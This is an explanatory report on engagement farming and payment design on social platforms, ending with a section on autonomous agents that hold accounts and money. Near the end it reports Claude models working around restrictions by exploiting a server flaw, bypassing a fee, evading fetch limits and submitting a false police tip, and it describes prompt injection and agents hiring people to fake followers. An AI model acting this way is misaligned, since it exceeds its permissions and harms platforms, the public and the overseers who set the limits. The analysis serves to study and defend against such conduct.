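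The test measures only what the platforms missed, so a platform that deleted every account would score 100%. To judge a detector, a payer also needs to know how many legitimate accounts it flags.

### How many flagged accounts are innocent

Even a small rate of false positives, meaning legitimate accounts that a detector wrongly flags, can affect many people when farmers are rare. Suppose a platform pays 1,000,000 accounts and 2% of them farm. A detector catches 95% of farming accounts and wrongly flags 1% of the others. It then flags

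0.95 × 20,000 = 19,000 farming accounts and 0.01 × 980,000 = 9,800 legitimate ones.

Of the 28,800 flagged accounts, 34% are legitimate. The detector also misses 1,000 farmers. Overall, 98.92% of its decisions are correct, but if the platform reported only that figure, readers would not learn how many flagged accounts were legitimate.

TRACE-Bot was built to find bots. If it found farmers equally well, its error rates would give a worse result. On Fox8-23, it caught 225 of the 228 bots and wrongly flagged 4 of the 228 people. On BotSim-24, it caught 199 of 200 bots and wrongly flagged 9 of 200 people.

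| Error rates from | Farming accounts flagged | Legitimate accounts flagged | Innocent share of those flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| The example above | 19,000 | 9,800 | 34% |
| TRACE-Bot on Fox8-23 | 19,737 | 17,193 | 47% |
| TRACE-Bot on BotSim-24 | 19,900 | 44,100 | 69% |

The false positive rate estimated from Fox8-23 is based on only four wrongly flagged accounts, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.5% to 4.4%. A test on a few hundred accounts is too small to show whether a detector is safe to use on a million.

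The share of flagged accounts that are innocent also depends on how common farming is. If 20% of accounts farmed, the detector in the example would flag 190,000 farmers and 8,000 innocent accounts, so 4% of the flagged accounts would be innocent. If the platform then drove away most farmers, until only 0.2% of accounts farmed, 84% of the flagged accounts would be innocent. The same detector can therefore work well while farming is common and become unfair once it is rare.

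A second check helps a great deal if it relies on different evidence. Suppose human reviewers confirm 95% of the farming accounts among the 28,800 flagged and wrongly confirm 5% of the legitimate ones. Then 18,050 farmers and 490 innocent people would lose their income, so fewer than 3% of those penalized would be innocent. At ten minutes each, the reviews would take 4,800 hours, or 600 eight-hour days. But if the reviewers have only the evidence the detector used, they are likely to repeat its mistakes.

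Outsiders can't do this calculation for the largest platforms. X has not published error rates for its purges, and creators who don't show their faces on YouTube can't find out how often its reviewers mistake them for farmers.

### Warpcast's spam labels

Warpcast, the main app for using Farcaster, came closer than most platforms to looking for farming itself. It defined spam as deliberately causing notifications that benefit the author and annoy the recipients. Its examples included posting generic replies written by a language model and following accounts in bulk. Warpcast said it did not matter whether a human controlled the account, since many bots were not spammy and many humans were.

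This definition doesn't quite match farming, because it includes people who pester strangers for attention and earn nothing, and excludes farmers whose posts annoy nobody. But it is based on what an account does to other users, which is closer to what a payer cares about than whether the account is automated.

Warpcast's model considered an account's past activity, its connections, the content of its messages, and how often other users had blocked it or taken similar action. Warpcast made the labels public in January 2025, and a new run on 30 January gave these results:

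| Label | Accounts | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Likely spammy (level 0) | 242,780 | 50% |
| Possibly spammy (level 1) | 198,138 | 41% |
| Unlikely to be spammy (level 2) | 43,778 | 9% |

Half of the accounts had Warpcast's worst spam label, which, according to Chasing Blossoms' *Warpcast Spam Labels and Starfish*, made an account ineligible for rewards. Users soon complained that Warpcast had called 91% of them spammers, but that figure includes accounts with the middle label, which means Warpcast was unsure about them.

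Warpcast paid only $5 a day to each of the 100 users with the highest scores, so almost none of the 242,780 accounts would have earned anything on a given day even without a label. It also ignored engagement from accounts it considered spammy, so a like from a friend with a bad label didn't raise an author's score.

Many users probably lost more in attention than in money. People who didn't follow a labelled account no longer saw when it tagged them, and they were less likely to see its replies. Other developers had begun using the labels to restrict access to their own tools. Some users suspected that the label hid their posts, and that the resulting lack of reactions made their accounts look even more like spam. They could not check this because Warpcast had not said whether it counted a lack of reactions against an account.

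Non-native English speakers had particular reason to worry, because many used ChatGPT to correct their posts, and other users advised them to stop because it made them sound like bots. Warpcast's definition did not forbid such help, but its examples included generic model-written replies, which an honest person's polished, impersonal posts could easily resemble.

Correcting mistakes was difficult because, as Chasing Blossoms wrote, there were too many accounts at level 0 to check one by one. At a minute each, checking them would take about 500 eight-hour working days. The article suggested instead that readers find the accounts they followed that had the label and vouch for the honest ones to Warpcast's team. One reader planned to report 36. This helps people with well-connected friends, but an honest newcomer whom nobody knows stays at level 0.

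The complaints don't show how many labels were wrong, because spammers and people who were labeled unfairly both have good reason to complain. Warpcast could have estimated the share of mistakes to within about five percentage points with fairly little work, by having people review a random sample of 400 accounts at level 0.

Warpcast's later weekly rewards relied less on a single label. Farcaster describes a score that gives an author fewer points for engagement from accounts that are new, often engage with spammy accounts, or have previously coordinated to boost others. With such a score, a mistake about one follower lowers an author's total by a few points. Previously, an author wrongly labeled level 0 could not earn any reward.

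## Designing payments that are harder to farm

A platform can also make farming less profitable by changing the terms on which it pays everyone. It doesn't have to detect farmers or accuse anyone, but the new terms also apply to honest creators, some of whom lose income they deserve.

### What to count

If a platform pays by the view, an operator gains nothing by splitting an audience among accounts. At an invented rate of $0.50 per thousand views, a million views earn $500 whether they go to one account or a hundred. Payments per account are much easier to multiply. If a platform pays $10 a month to every account that posts daily, a hundred accounts earn $1,000, and a script can do the posting at almost no cost.

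The platform can penalise splitting views across accounts by paying nothing for each account's first 50,000 views a month. At $0.50 per thousand views, one account with a million views then earns $475, while a hundred accounts with 10,000 views each earn nothing. This deters operators who run many weak accounts, but not one whose single account does well. An honest writer with 10,000 views a month also loses the $5 she would have earned. That is a small sum, but some beginners may give up without it.

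Platforms can also make each attempt more expensive, as TikTok does by paying only for videos longer than a minute. This deters operators who post hundreds of cheap clips in the hope that one succeeds. It also excludes honest creators whose best work is short, and it becomes less effective as generated video gets cheaper.

Ideally, a platform would pay creators for what they add to the site as a whole. X came close to measuring this when it hid its 30 best-paid accounts from some users, but the method doesn't work for one small account at a time. Suppose an account raises the average time people spend on the site by 0.01%, and that time varies between users with a standard deviation equal to the average. The platform would need about 1.6 billion users in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the effect at the 5% significance level.

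The platform could instead test whole categories, such as cooking videos or posts that provoke arguments about celebrities, and set a pay rate for each. Farmers would then earn less in the categories they had filled with poor work, but so would honest creators there.

### Whose attention to count

Fake viewers are profitable when they bring in more than they cost, as Michael Smith's bots did. A platform can prevent this by dividing each subscriber's fee only among the creators that subscriber watched. If a subscription costs $10 a month and creators receive 55% of it, a bot's owner can earn back at most $5.50 of each monthly fee, and so loses at least $4.50.

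The same limit applies to groups of real people. If 50 subscribers watch only one another's videos, they get back an average of $5.50 each, which covers part of their subscription fees but earns them no profit. An operator whose generated videos attract genuine subscribers can still earn as much as before.

This rule hurts honest creators whose audiences can't or won't pay, such as those who write for teenagers or for readers in poor countries. Kaito weighted attention by the viewer's reputation, which hurts newcomers instead.

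### How long to make an account wait

A waiting period deters farmers because their accounts tend not to last. A wait of T days multiplies the income in the earlier profit formula by (1 − h)^T, the chance that an account survives it, and leaves the costs unchanged:

expected lifetime profit = ((1 − h)^T × r − c)/h − s.

The earlier figures were an income r of $0.50 a day, a running cost c of $0.05 a day, a set-up cost s of $5 and a daily chance of removal h of 0.02. With these figures, only 16.2% of accounts survive a 90-day wait, and the expected profit of $17.50 becomes an expected loss of about $3.44.

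An honest newcomer whom the platform never removes loses 90 days of income to the wait, or $45 at the same rate. The average farmer loses $20.94, because most farming accounts would not last 90 days. But if the newcomer keeps posting for three years, the wait takes only 8% of her income, compared with 84% of the farmer's.

The wait works only if the platform removes farming accounts before it ends. The table shows how long the wait would have to be to reduce the farmer's profit to zero, using two of the removal rates given earlier for real accounts and the invented rate.

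| Daily chance of removal (h) | Where the rate comes from | Wait needed | Cost to an honest newcomer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.003 | TikTok accounts lost or renamed | 679 days | $340 |
| 0.02 | Invented example | 60 days | $30 |
| 0.048 | Accounts selling engagement on X | 11 days | $5.50 |

A platform that rarely removes farmers would thus have to make everyone wait almost two years. Operators can also prepare for a wait. If unused accounts are free to keep and attract no attention, an operator can open a hundred of them 90 days early and lose only time. A platform can make this harder by requiring activity during the wait, as X does by requiring 500,000 impressions in 90 days. Even then, an operator may be able to buy an old account from someone who no longer uses it.

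Delaying payment is fairer to honest newcomers than refusing to pay them during a waiting period, because they eventually receive everything they earn. Suppose an account earns money from its first day, but the platform releases each day's income 90 days later, and only if the account still exists. If a farmer's account earns r per day and has a probability h of being removed each day, the farmer's expected income is (1 − h)^90 × r/h, the same as with a 90-day waiting period. A delay also affects established accounts whose owners start to farm, which a waiting period for new accounts does not.

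Delaying payouts most hurts creators who need the money for this month's rent. It also makes a wrongful removal more expensive, because the platform may be holding up to 90 days of the creator's income.

### Deposits and proof of personhood

A platform could ask for a deposit and keep the money if it removes the account for farming. The formula assumes that every farming account is eventually removed, so a deposit of $17.50 would cancel the profit in the example. At TikTok's removal rate, the deposit would have to be $145. The platform would also need to hold the deposit for some time after an account closed, or farmers would close their accounts and withdraw the money before they were caught.

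Honest creators get a deposit back, unlike a subscription fee, but some can't afford to put one down. A platform that keeps forfeited deposits also profits when it wrongly takes one from an honest creator, so it would be better to give the money to somebody else.

Proof of personhood means showing that an account belongs to a living person who has not already registered another one. The evidence might be an identity document or a scan of a face or an iris. If a platform allowed each person one paid account, the operator in the earlier example, who made $35 a day from 100 accounts, would make 35 cents a day.

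Operators could respond by paying other people to register for them. In the example, this is worthwhile if a person charges less than $17.50. The platform can make this harder by banning the person along with the account. An operator who runs 100 accounts and loses two a day would then need 730 new people a year, and it would be difficult to recruit that many without the platform finding out. But a channel that earns hundreds of thousands of dollars can easily afford to pay one stranger to register.

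A test of personhood limits how many accounts an operator can run, but it doesn't show who or what produced the posts. The paid actors on YouTube's ghost channels read AI-assisted scripts, but they were real people and could have passed any such test. Wang, Pang and Pavlou (2021) write in *Cure or Poison?* that identity verification makes users more responsible for their behaviour online, but a person who is responsible for an account can still let a model write everything on it.

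Identity checks exclude honest people who have no documents or have good reason to stay anonymous, such as an employee who writes about misconduct in her industry. They also reduce creators' privacy, though less on platforms that pay by bank transfer, which already know their creators' names, than in schemes that pay into crypto wallets.

### Refusing to pay for AI-made work

Some platforms don't pay for AI-made work at all. Gao, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Governance of AI-Generated Content*, reviewed the published rules of 40 popular social media platforms, collected between April and June 2025. Of these platforms, 27 had explicit rules on AI-generated content, but only six restricted earning money from it. Medium, Pixiv and Reddit banned earning any money from it, while DeviantArt, Patreon and SoundCloud set conditions. DeviantArt, for instance, let people sell AI-made work if they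 labelled it, and SoundCloud approved only music made with its partners' AI tools.

The review counted only rules that mention AI, and platforms might not follow their rules exactly. It also predates X's current scheme, which excludes automated content.

A ban deters operators who expect the platform to catch them, but it has little effect on one who lies about using AI and has another account ready. Only Medium and SoundCloud described how they detect violations of their payment rules, and only Medium had a form for reporting violations.

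Gao and colleagues found no platform that offered an appeal to people accused of breaking these rules. Medium told members that expulsion from its payment programme for this reason was final. Some platforms also label work as AI-generated, but only Pinterest and Vimeo let people object if the label was wrong. The lack of appeals is a serious fault because even a fairly accurate detector can flag thousands of innocent people when farming is rare.

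A ban also requires a definition of AI-generated content, and only nine of the platforms gave one. Pixiv's definition covers work in which AI does all or most of the production. TikTok's covers any image, video or audio that AI has generated or modified. If a platform applied a definition that broad to payments, a film-maker could lose her income for using AI to remove background noise. Medium exempts grammar and spelling checkers from its disclosure rule, which protects many people who write in a second language.

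### Disclosure backed by penalties

A platform can instead pay for AI-made work on condition that creators disclose it. Wu and colleagues built their model to find out when this benefits the platform. Each creator makes one item, either by hand or with AI, which costs less and may be better or worse. Viewers value an item labelled as AI-made at only a fraction f of its quality v, and this fraction varies evenly between 0 and 1 across creators. The detector is right with probability β. If it catches a creator who concealed the use of AI, viewers discount the item by a further factor k and the platform imposes a penalty p. Before production costs, the creator earns a fixed share of

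- f × v, if the creator discloses the use of AI;
- β(f × k × v − p) + (1 − β)v, if the creator conceals it.

The table shows the resulting profits for three creators when there is no penalty. It uses values from the paper's illustrations: a detector that is right 60% of the time, k = 0.8, a creator's share of 70% and a cost of 0.5 for making an item by hand. It also assumes that AI-made and human work both have a quality of 1, and that AI-made work costs half as much to make.

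| Value that viewers place on labelled work (f) | Made by hand | AI, disclosed | AI, concealed | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.20 | −0.04 | 0.13 | Make it by hand |
| 0.6 | 0.20 | 0.17 | 0.23 | Conceal |
| 0.9 | 0.20 | 0.38 | 0.33 | Disclose |

In this example, a penalty of about 0.11 is enough to make concealment unprofitable for everyone. By the model's equations, the platform then earns about 5% more than with its detector alone, and creators as a group earn about 11% less.

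A disclosure rule raises the platform's profit only when AI's quality and its cost advantage are both moderate. If AI-made work is poor, the rule mostly discourages people from using AI and gains the platform little. If the work is very good, labels make viewers undervalue it, and the platform does best with no penalty. Creators' total profit falls whenever the platform introduces the rule.

The model leaves out much of what makes farming profitable. It assumes that each creator publishes one item, so nobody can flood the platform, and that engagement rises with quality, so nobody can farm it. An operator with a hundred disposable accounts also has little reputation to lose. Wu and colleagues assume that if the detector flags a person's handmade work, that person can appeal successfully at no cost, which is hard to reconcile with what Gao and colleagues found in the platforms' rules.

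### A bonus that requires no detector

*Content Platform GenAI Regulation via Compensation* (Chaimanowong, 2026) assumes that a platform can't detect AI-made work at all. The paper proposes a fixed bonus for every item whose ordinary income reaches a threshold, no matter how the creator made it.

The model concerns variations on a single subject, such as pictures of a dog with a tennis ball. Each creator can make a favourite variation by hand, at a cost, or take a random one from an AI model for nothing. The AI model produces some variations too often and others too rarely. An item earns more when few others serve the same taste:

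income = base rate × (demand/supply)^α,

where α is between 0 and 1. High income is therefore a sign that the AI model rarely produces items of that kind.

In one of Chaimanowong's examples, viewers want common and unusual pictures equally, but the AI model makes common ones 85% of the time, and α is 0.5. If everyone uses AI, the supply of unusual pictures is 0.3 times the demand, so each earns √(1/0.3) ≈ 1.83 times the base rate. A common picture earns 0.77 times the base rate.

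Making a picture by hand costs as much as the base rate, so a person who makes an unusual one keeps 0.83 times the base rate. An AI picture costs nothing and earns 0.93 times the base rate on average, since it is occasionally unusual by luck. Everyone therefore uses AI, although viewers would like more unusual pictures. A bonus of 0.12 times the base rate for unusual pictures is enough to make working by hand more profitable, because people who make unusual pictures by hand always receive it and people who use AI receive it only 15% of the time.

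In a simulation with a poorly trained AI model, a bonus raised the platform's profit by about 3%. Lowering the bonus threshold increased revenue, but by less than the extra bonuses cost. Chaimanowong then ran ten rounds in which each new AI model was trained on what creators had published in the previous round. Without a bonus, the content gradually converged on a style that few viewers wanted. The best scheme tested raised total profit over the ten rounds by about 8%.

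The argument for a bonus weakens as AI improves. If the AI model in the picture example makes unusual pictures 20% of the time instead of 15%, the platform does best by paying no bonus and letting everyone use AI. Chaimanowong also argues that this kind of bonus is among the most profitable schemes a platform could choose, but when α is 0.5, the proof applies only if the platform keeps at most two-thirds of the revenue. In the paper's numerical examples, the platform keeps 85% or 90%.

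The scheme would deter someone who uses AI to make one ordinary picture, but a farmer could exploit it. Creators in the model publish at most one item and can't direct the AI towards whatever is scarce. In practice, a farmer could publish 1,000 generated pictures and collect the bonus on about 150 of them, at least until unusual pictures stopped being scarce. The farmer could then generate more of the kind that had earned it. A threshold also gives anyone just below it a strong reason to buy fake views. Honest creators with small audiences would keep their ordinary income but rarely receive the bonus.

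### Do platforms want less farming?

A platform will adopt these measures only if it expects to benefit from them. *Economics of Social Media Fake Accounts* (Huang and Liu, 2025) gives a reason to doubt that it will. In the paper's model, an influencer of high or low quality can buy fake followers. Some users can judge the influencer's quality, while others rely on the number of followers. Advertisers pay according to how many real people they expect to reach, and the platform takes a share. The platform can make fake accounts more expensive, but this costs money and inconveniences honest users. Huang and Liu prove that a platform interested only in profit makes no effort to do so.

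A platform can profit from fake followers because users follow more influencers when they can't tell good ones from poor ones. Suppose users differ in how much they care about quality, with values spread evenly from 0 to 1, and each follows an influencer if that value times the expected quality exceeds 2. The share who follow is then 1 − 2/quality. A good influencer with a quality of 20 attracts 90% of users and a poor one with a quality of 5 attracts 60%, for an average of 75% if both are equally common. If fake followers make the two look the same, users expect a quality of 12.5 and 84% follow each. The poor influencer gains 24 percentage points while the good one loses 6, so the platform has a larger audience to sell.

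A modest effort against fake accounts can increase their number. Extra security checks annoy real users, who give up on low-quality influencers more readily than on good ones. The low-quality influencers then have to buy more fake followers to keep up.

Huang and Liu modelled bought followers, not reward farming, and a reward scheme changes who bears the cost. A platform that pays a fixed rate per view from its own funds loses money on each farmed view. If it divides a fixed pool among creators instead, honest creators bear the loss, so the platform has less reason to stop the farming.

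Weibo, a Chinese social network similar to X, runs its own automated commenter, CommentRobot, which uses a language model to write uninvited comments under people's posts. It had more than 1.7 million followers by June 2025, according to *Is AI mingling or bullying me?* (2025). When people address it directly, it answers about 40% of the time, as Gies Business (2025) reports.

Yang Gao, Maggie Mengqing Zhang and Mikhail Lysyakov measured the bot's effect in *Does Social Bot Help Socialize?*, using more than 106,000 posts by 64,000 users from January 2024. Posts that received a comment from the bot got 23% more comments and 11% more likes, according to INFORMS's *Research Finds AI-Powered Bots Increase Social Media Post Engagement* (2025). Much of the extra discussion was between people, without the bot. The researchers also ran a randomised experiment with 348 active users. Its results supported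 their findings, which makes it less likely that the bot had just chosen posts that would have done well anyway.

So a platform can gain engagement from the kind of automated reply that X has spent much of 2026 trying to remove. The gain was limited, because users who received comments did not post more afterwards. The study doesn't show that farmed replies have the same effect. Relevant comments worked better, and a farmer who replies to thousands of strangers has less reason than Weibo to make each reply relevant.

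Farming can also drive away the people who provide a platform's income. Huang and Liu describe an advertisement that a Weibo user with 3.8 million followers posted in October 2019. It received 121,000 views and thousands of likes within 50 minutes but brought the advertiser no customers. After a result like that, an advertiser will probably pay less next time or go elsewhere. Ordinary users may leave too. X's users spent more time on the site when it hid the best-paid accounts from them.

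Huang and Liu's model leaves out some of this harm, because its fake accounts mislead people but don't hurt them directly. Huang and Liu expect platforms to make more effort where fake accounts do cause direct harm. Real platforms already make some effort. Facebook, for example, closed 1.6 billion fake accounts in the first quarter of 2022. It is easier to believe a less extreme result from the same model, that a platform never does more against fake accounts than its users would want and sometimes does less.

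Whether farming seems good for business depends on how far ahead a platform's managers look. Suppose farmed posts immediately add 2% to the number of advertisements people see, but drive away 0.5% of users each month. After four months, the platform would show fewer advertisements than it would have without farming. A manager who looked only at the first quarter's figures would conclude that farming was good for business.

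## Monitoring agents that hold accounts and money

Payment rules work by giving operators a reason to post some things rather than others, but an operator who uses an autonomous agent may never choose what it posts. Anyone with a cheap subscription can now have such an agent.

OpenAI launched its version, called dots, on 29 September 2026. Each dot has its own cloud computer and can work around the clock and connect to more than 4,000 apps, according to OpenAI's *dots のご紹介* (2026). TechSpot's *OpenAI takes on Meta Muse with always-on Dots agents* (2026) presents them as a rival to Meta's agent, Muse. On 2 December, OpenAI opened dots to ChatGPT Plus subscribers worldwide.

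### One approval, many actions

Dots still need permission for some actions. *Dots opens up* (Ortiz, 2026) reports that users must approve purchases made through ChatGPT's Wallet feature. In an example from OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*, a dot detects a price drop on a television its owner bought and starts a refund request once the owner agrees.

One approval can cover many actions. According to Xcelcor's *ChatGPT dots can now sign in to websites for you* (2026), once the owner approves a login, the dot stays signed in until the session expires or the owner clears the cookies. On a social network, that could be long enough for hundreds of posts unless something else stops them. OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026) lists two further safeguards: rules the user can set and a separate check before a dot acts.

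Having to approve every action would defeat the purpose of having an agent. If an agent that runs a social media account takes 300 actions a day and its owner spends ten seconds on each, the approvals take 50 minutes a day. Most people would soon start clicking "yes" without reading the requests.

An agent that can browse, post, pay and hire people can farm engagement rewards. It can read the payment rules and track its own earnings, buy a subscription or followers, and hire someone for tasks that require a person, such as passing an identity check. An agent given a goal such as "make my account earn $200 a month" may start farming even if its owner never thought of it.

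Dots are also exposed to prompt injection, the kind of hidden instructions found on Moltbook. Xcelcor reports that OpenAI says its protections reduce the risk but don't remove it. If a farmer hid instructions to like posts and follow accounts, any signed-in agent that obeyed them would supply engagement from a genuine account.

### Who can see what

Four parties can observe an agent that earns money from posts, and each has different records.

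| Observer | What it can see | What it can't see |
|---|---|---|
| The platform | Posts, followers, timing, devices | The agent's goal, and payments made elsewhere |
| The payer | Who receives how much | How the account came to qualify |
| The model provider | Prompts, outputs and the results the agent reads | Most of what happens after publication |
| The operator | The goal, the bill and whatever the agent reports | Any step that nobody looks up |

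The platform and the payer may be the same company, as at X, or separate ones, as when Kaito paid for posts on X.

Suppose a candle-maker tells her agent to get her account into a platform's reward scheme and gives it $600 for promotion. The scheme requires 500 followers and forbids buying them. The agent goes to an online marketplace and offers 500 people $1 each to follow her. A week later the account qualifies and begins to earn $15 a month.

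The platform sees 500 real people in many countries, on their own phones, follow a candle account within a week, which could also happen after a popular video. The payer sees one woman with a valid identity document and one unshared bank account.

The model's provider can see by far the most, since it has the agent's goal, its reasoning and the text of the offer. But the provider also handles millions of other sessions, and a small business that pays people for promotion is usually doing nothing wrong. To recognise that this agent is farming rewards, the provider would have to know the rules of the reward scheme. If the agent planned the campaign with one company's model and wrote the offer with another's, neither company would see the whole campaign.

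The candle-maker sees a $500 charge for promotion and a message that she now has 520 followers. She has no reason to ask where they came from. She might notice that the $500 will take almost three years to earn back. That would have deterred a competent engagement farmer, but the agent went ahead because she had asked it to qualify, not to make a profit.

The platform could settle the matter with the provider's or the marketplace's records. But the provider can't hand over customers' conversations just because a platform wants to see them, and the platform wouldn't know which ones to ask for.

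### What providers have caught

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has found operations that used many of the methods of engagement farming. In 2025 it reported that a professional service selling political influence through fake accounts had used Claude to write content and to decide when the accounts would comment on, like or share real users' posts. The service ran more than 100 accounts, according to AI Incident Database's *Influence-as-a-service operators*. Candid.Technology reported that the service kept a record of each persona's engagement history and instructed its bots to respond with humour or sarcasm when accused of being bots.

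A like contains no text for a detector to examine, so the platform sees only that it happened. Anthropic could see the model decide to give it, but could not confirm what the operators did with the model's decisions.

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes nine influence operations that the company stopped between December 2025 and August 2026. One, which Anthropic linked to a technology company in Istanbul, managed about 1,000 fake accounts on X and aimed them mainly at Malaysian voters. Its software "warmed up" each account to make it look real before use, and renewed its cookies and internet addresses. A dashboard tracked likes and views and let operators set how many artificial views each target should get, with one request for a million. The dashboard's totals came from the operators' own tools, so Anthropic could not check them.

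The operators in these cases wanted influence, or money from clients who wanted it, and Anthropic does not describe them as collecting platform rewards. An engagement farmer would need the same warmed-up accounts and could use the same dashboard, but would be harder for a provider to spot, because a request for 50 cheerful posts about crypto could be ordinary marketing work, unlike a request for forged evidence against a politician.

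In a case from Kenya, one person asked Claude for batches of exactly 50 political posts that would look like spontaneous public opinion, and used the same template to advertise shops. Anyone who read only the advertising sessions might well have thought they were ordinary work. Anthropic began to investigate after a tip from OpenAI, which had noticed a repeat offender on its own platform. Each provider had seen part of the activity, and sharing information mattered more than either one's detector.

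Providers also face their own version of the Sybil problem. A man in Bangladesh rotated through 29 Claude accounts to produce fake political news in batches of 15 headlines and three stories. He made at least 1,500 headlines, or about 100 batches, which is three or four per account if he divided them evenly. An account rarely looks alarming after so few batches, so Anthropic had to connect the accounts to each other, much as a social network has to connect fake profiles.

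Anthropic writes that it may catch an operation while the operators are still building it, but that once the operation goes live, it relies on outside researchers, other companies and public reporting to see what happens. Most of the content it found drew little or no real engagement, possibly because Anthropic stopped several operations early or because most such operations fail anyway. The company describes its published cases as notable rather than typical, so they can't be used to estimate what share of misuse it catches.

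Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it on their own computer, so there may be no provider to detect misuse. If the operators in the Malaysian case had used one, nobody else would have seen their plans, their code for avoiding detection or their request for a million views. X would have had only the accounts' behaviour as evidence, and no AI company could have banned the operators.

Engagement farmers would lose little by switching to a downloaded model, because short posts don't require a strong one. El and Zou's experiments on training for engagement used open-weight models small enough for one graphics processor. Building the software that manages a thousand accounts is harder, so an operator might use a leading company's model for that and a downloaded one for the posts. The company could then notice the operation only while the operator was building the software.

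### Agents that hire people

The marketplace where the candle-maker's agent found its followers is invented, but RentAHuman.ai is a real one, opened in February 2026 so that AI agents could hire people. In *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans*, Mehta and Deshkumar (2026) collected the 303 offers of work, or bounties, publicly visible there on 20 February. The oldest was about two weeks old, and together they had places for 12,049 workers.

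Of the 303 bounties, 204 came through the ordinary website, 52 through an API and 47 through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard that lets models operate other software. The API and MCP bounties make up 32.7% of the total, but the share posted by autonomous agents could be higher or lower, because a person can write a script that uses an API and an agent can operate a website. The busiest MCP account posted 20 bounties with a median gap of 28 seconds, which suggests that software submitted them but doesn't show whether a person had decided what to post.

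The two researchers labelled every bounty separately, settled their disagreements, and classed five as social media manipulation. The median pay was $1 per worker, and one campaign was meant to recruit 500 people to follow an account. Three of the five came from an account that was connected through MCP and advertised giveaways for people who followed and commented. Five bounties from a site's first weeks are enough to show that such offers exist, but they are almost no evidence of how common the offers are.

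Software agents can now hire people to follow accounts, but people were selling follows long before that. Mehta and Deshkumar cite earlier research that found about 30% of jobs on Freelancer.com involved abuse such as opening accounts in bulk or manipulating social media.

A person hired to follow an account does so by hand, on an ordinary phone, at whatever hour suits them. The worker's own account may be years old, with real friends and an irregular history. A detector that looks for fast replies, repeated sequences of actions or machine-written text will therefore find none of these signs.

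Mehta and Deshkumar conclude that such engagement is by definition indistinguishable from ordinary activity. This is true of one follow but probably not of 500. Suppose a network has 100 million users, and two unrelated pages on it, a candle shop and a crypto exchange, have 500 followers each. If people chose pages at random, the two would be expected to share 500 × 500 / 100,000,000, or 0.0025, followers. Real people share tastes and countries, so the true figure would be higher, but 40 shared followers would still be very odd. Workers who take one job after another would produce this kind of overlap.

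The offer is also evidence, because it has to name the account workers are meant to follow. The researchers downloaded the bounties without logging in, and a platform could do the same and search them for accounts it pays. This would stop working if buyers sent the account name privately after a worker applied.

Cost limits the buying of followers more than detection does. At $1 each, 500 followers cost $500, which the farming account in the earlier example would take 1,000 days to earn. Only an agent that earns much more, or one that doesn't track its spending, would buy that many.

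Some buyers may not pay at all. One of the researchers applied for a bounty, followed the Instagram page as instructed and sent a screenshot. The buyer never accepted the application or paid, but gained a follower. In 35 of the 37 bounties marked as completed, the buyer had officially hired nobody. The researchers took this to mean that buyers often take the work without paying, although some may just have closed an offer they no longer needed.

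Mehta and Deshkumar also tested seven simple rules for screening bounties, such as looking for requests to open accounts or for many places at low pay. The rules flagged 52 bounties, one of which the researchers considered harmless, and caught all five social media campaigns. The rules are likely to do worse in practice, because the researchers wrote them after labelling the bounties and tested them on the same 303, and because a buyer who knew the rules could reword an offer. The study's counts of abusive bounties also differ, with 35 in its six categories of abuse and 51 in the test of the rules.

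### Agents that work around restrictions

The candle-maker could have told her agent not to buy followers. That might not have been enough, because there is recent evidence that agents sometimes don't follow instructions.

On 9 October 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude models had taken unintended actions on real websites during tests and internal use. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes four kinds:

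- using a basic software flaw to run commands on a server;
- submitting a sensitive form that the model should not have submitted;
- getting around a restriction to reach data that required a token or a fee;
- using link-shortening services to evade limits on a tool for fetching web pages.

Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that Anthropic said most of the behaviour was a form of "persistence", in which Claude works around a restriction instead of stopping when it can't complete a task as given.

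In the best-known case, a model did something its developers clearly didn't want but had not explicitly forbidden, so the case is weaker evidence of disobedience than it first appears. On 18 July, Claude Haiku 4.5 was inventing and performing sample tasks on randomly chosen web pages. One page was about an unsolved murder in Philadelphia and had a police form for tips. The model wrote that it remembered seeing someone who matched the description, though the site gave no description. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), the model's instructions told it not to log in, create accounts, buy anything or submit anything destructive, but did not rule out submitting forms.

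The cases involving the fee and the fetching limit are closer to what a payer should worry about, because in both the model found a way around an obstacle. A platform's rules are similar obstacles, so an agent that can't reply through X's API might use a browser instead.

None of these actions earned Claude views, followers or money, so they are not evidence that engagement rewards cause misconduct. Anthropic's examples also can't establish how often an agent would behave this way, and Anthropic says the real-world effects were minimal. The report supports the conclusion that an instruction or a technical limit does not guarantee what an agent with internet access will do.

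### Labels for agents

An agent identifier is a label or credential that lets a website recognize an agent and, ideally, identify who is responsible for it. X requires something similar for accounts not run by a human. OpenAI lists agent identity among the measures it uses to run its own persistent agents.

RentAHuman.ai shows why it matters who labels a poster as human or agent. Each bounty had a field for the type of poster, which was set to "human" for 300 of the 303 bounties, including all 99 that came through the API or MCP. The site's servers also gave every poster a code based on how the poster had logged in, which was much harder to fake, and the researchers relied on it. But because the code records only the login method, an agent that uses the website in a browser gets the same code as a person.

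The main difficulty with identifiers is that dishonest operators won't use them. On X, an operator who truthfully labels an agent gives up any payment. Dots can sign in with their owners' saved logins, so a website's staff may not know that an agent is acting unless OpenAI tells them. Labels can't be the main defence against farming, but they would still help staff work out whom to contact after an honest mistake.

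### Limits on spending

A spending limit is easier to enforce, because the wallet or card company can refuse the payment whatever it is for. A limit of $100 would have stopped the candle-maker's agent from hiring 500 people. Mehta and Deshkumar propose requiring a person to approve any bounty above a set price or number of workers.

An agent can get around a limit on each purchase by splitting a large purchase into smaller ones. If bounties for more than 100 workers need approval, it can post five bounties for 100 workers each. A limit on total monthly spending avoids this problem. The limit should count everything the agent spends, not spending minus income, because otherwise an agent that made money from farming could use it to keep expanding.

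The more serious objection is that an agent can do a lot of harm for very little money. At the prices given earlier, $5 pays for writing and publishing about 330 posts on X. The false tip to the police and the follow that the researcher gave away cost nothing. A spending limit therefore does little to protect other people's attention, though it protects the owner's money well.

### Records of what the agent did

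An action log records what an agent read and did, and when. The candle-maker could use one to find out how she got her followers, and researchers could use one to determine whether an agent on Moltbook started minting on its own initiative.

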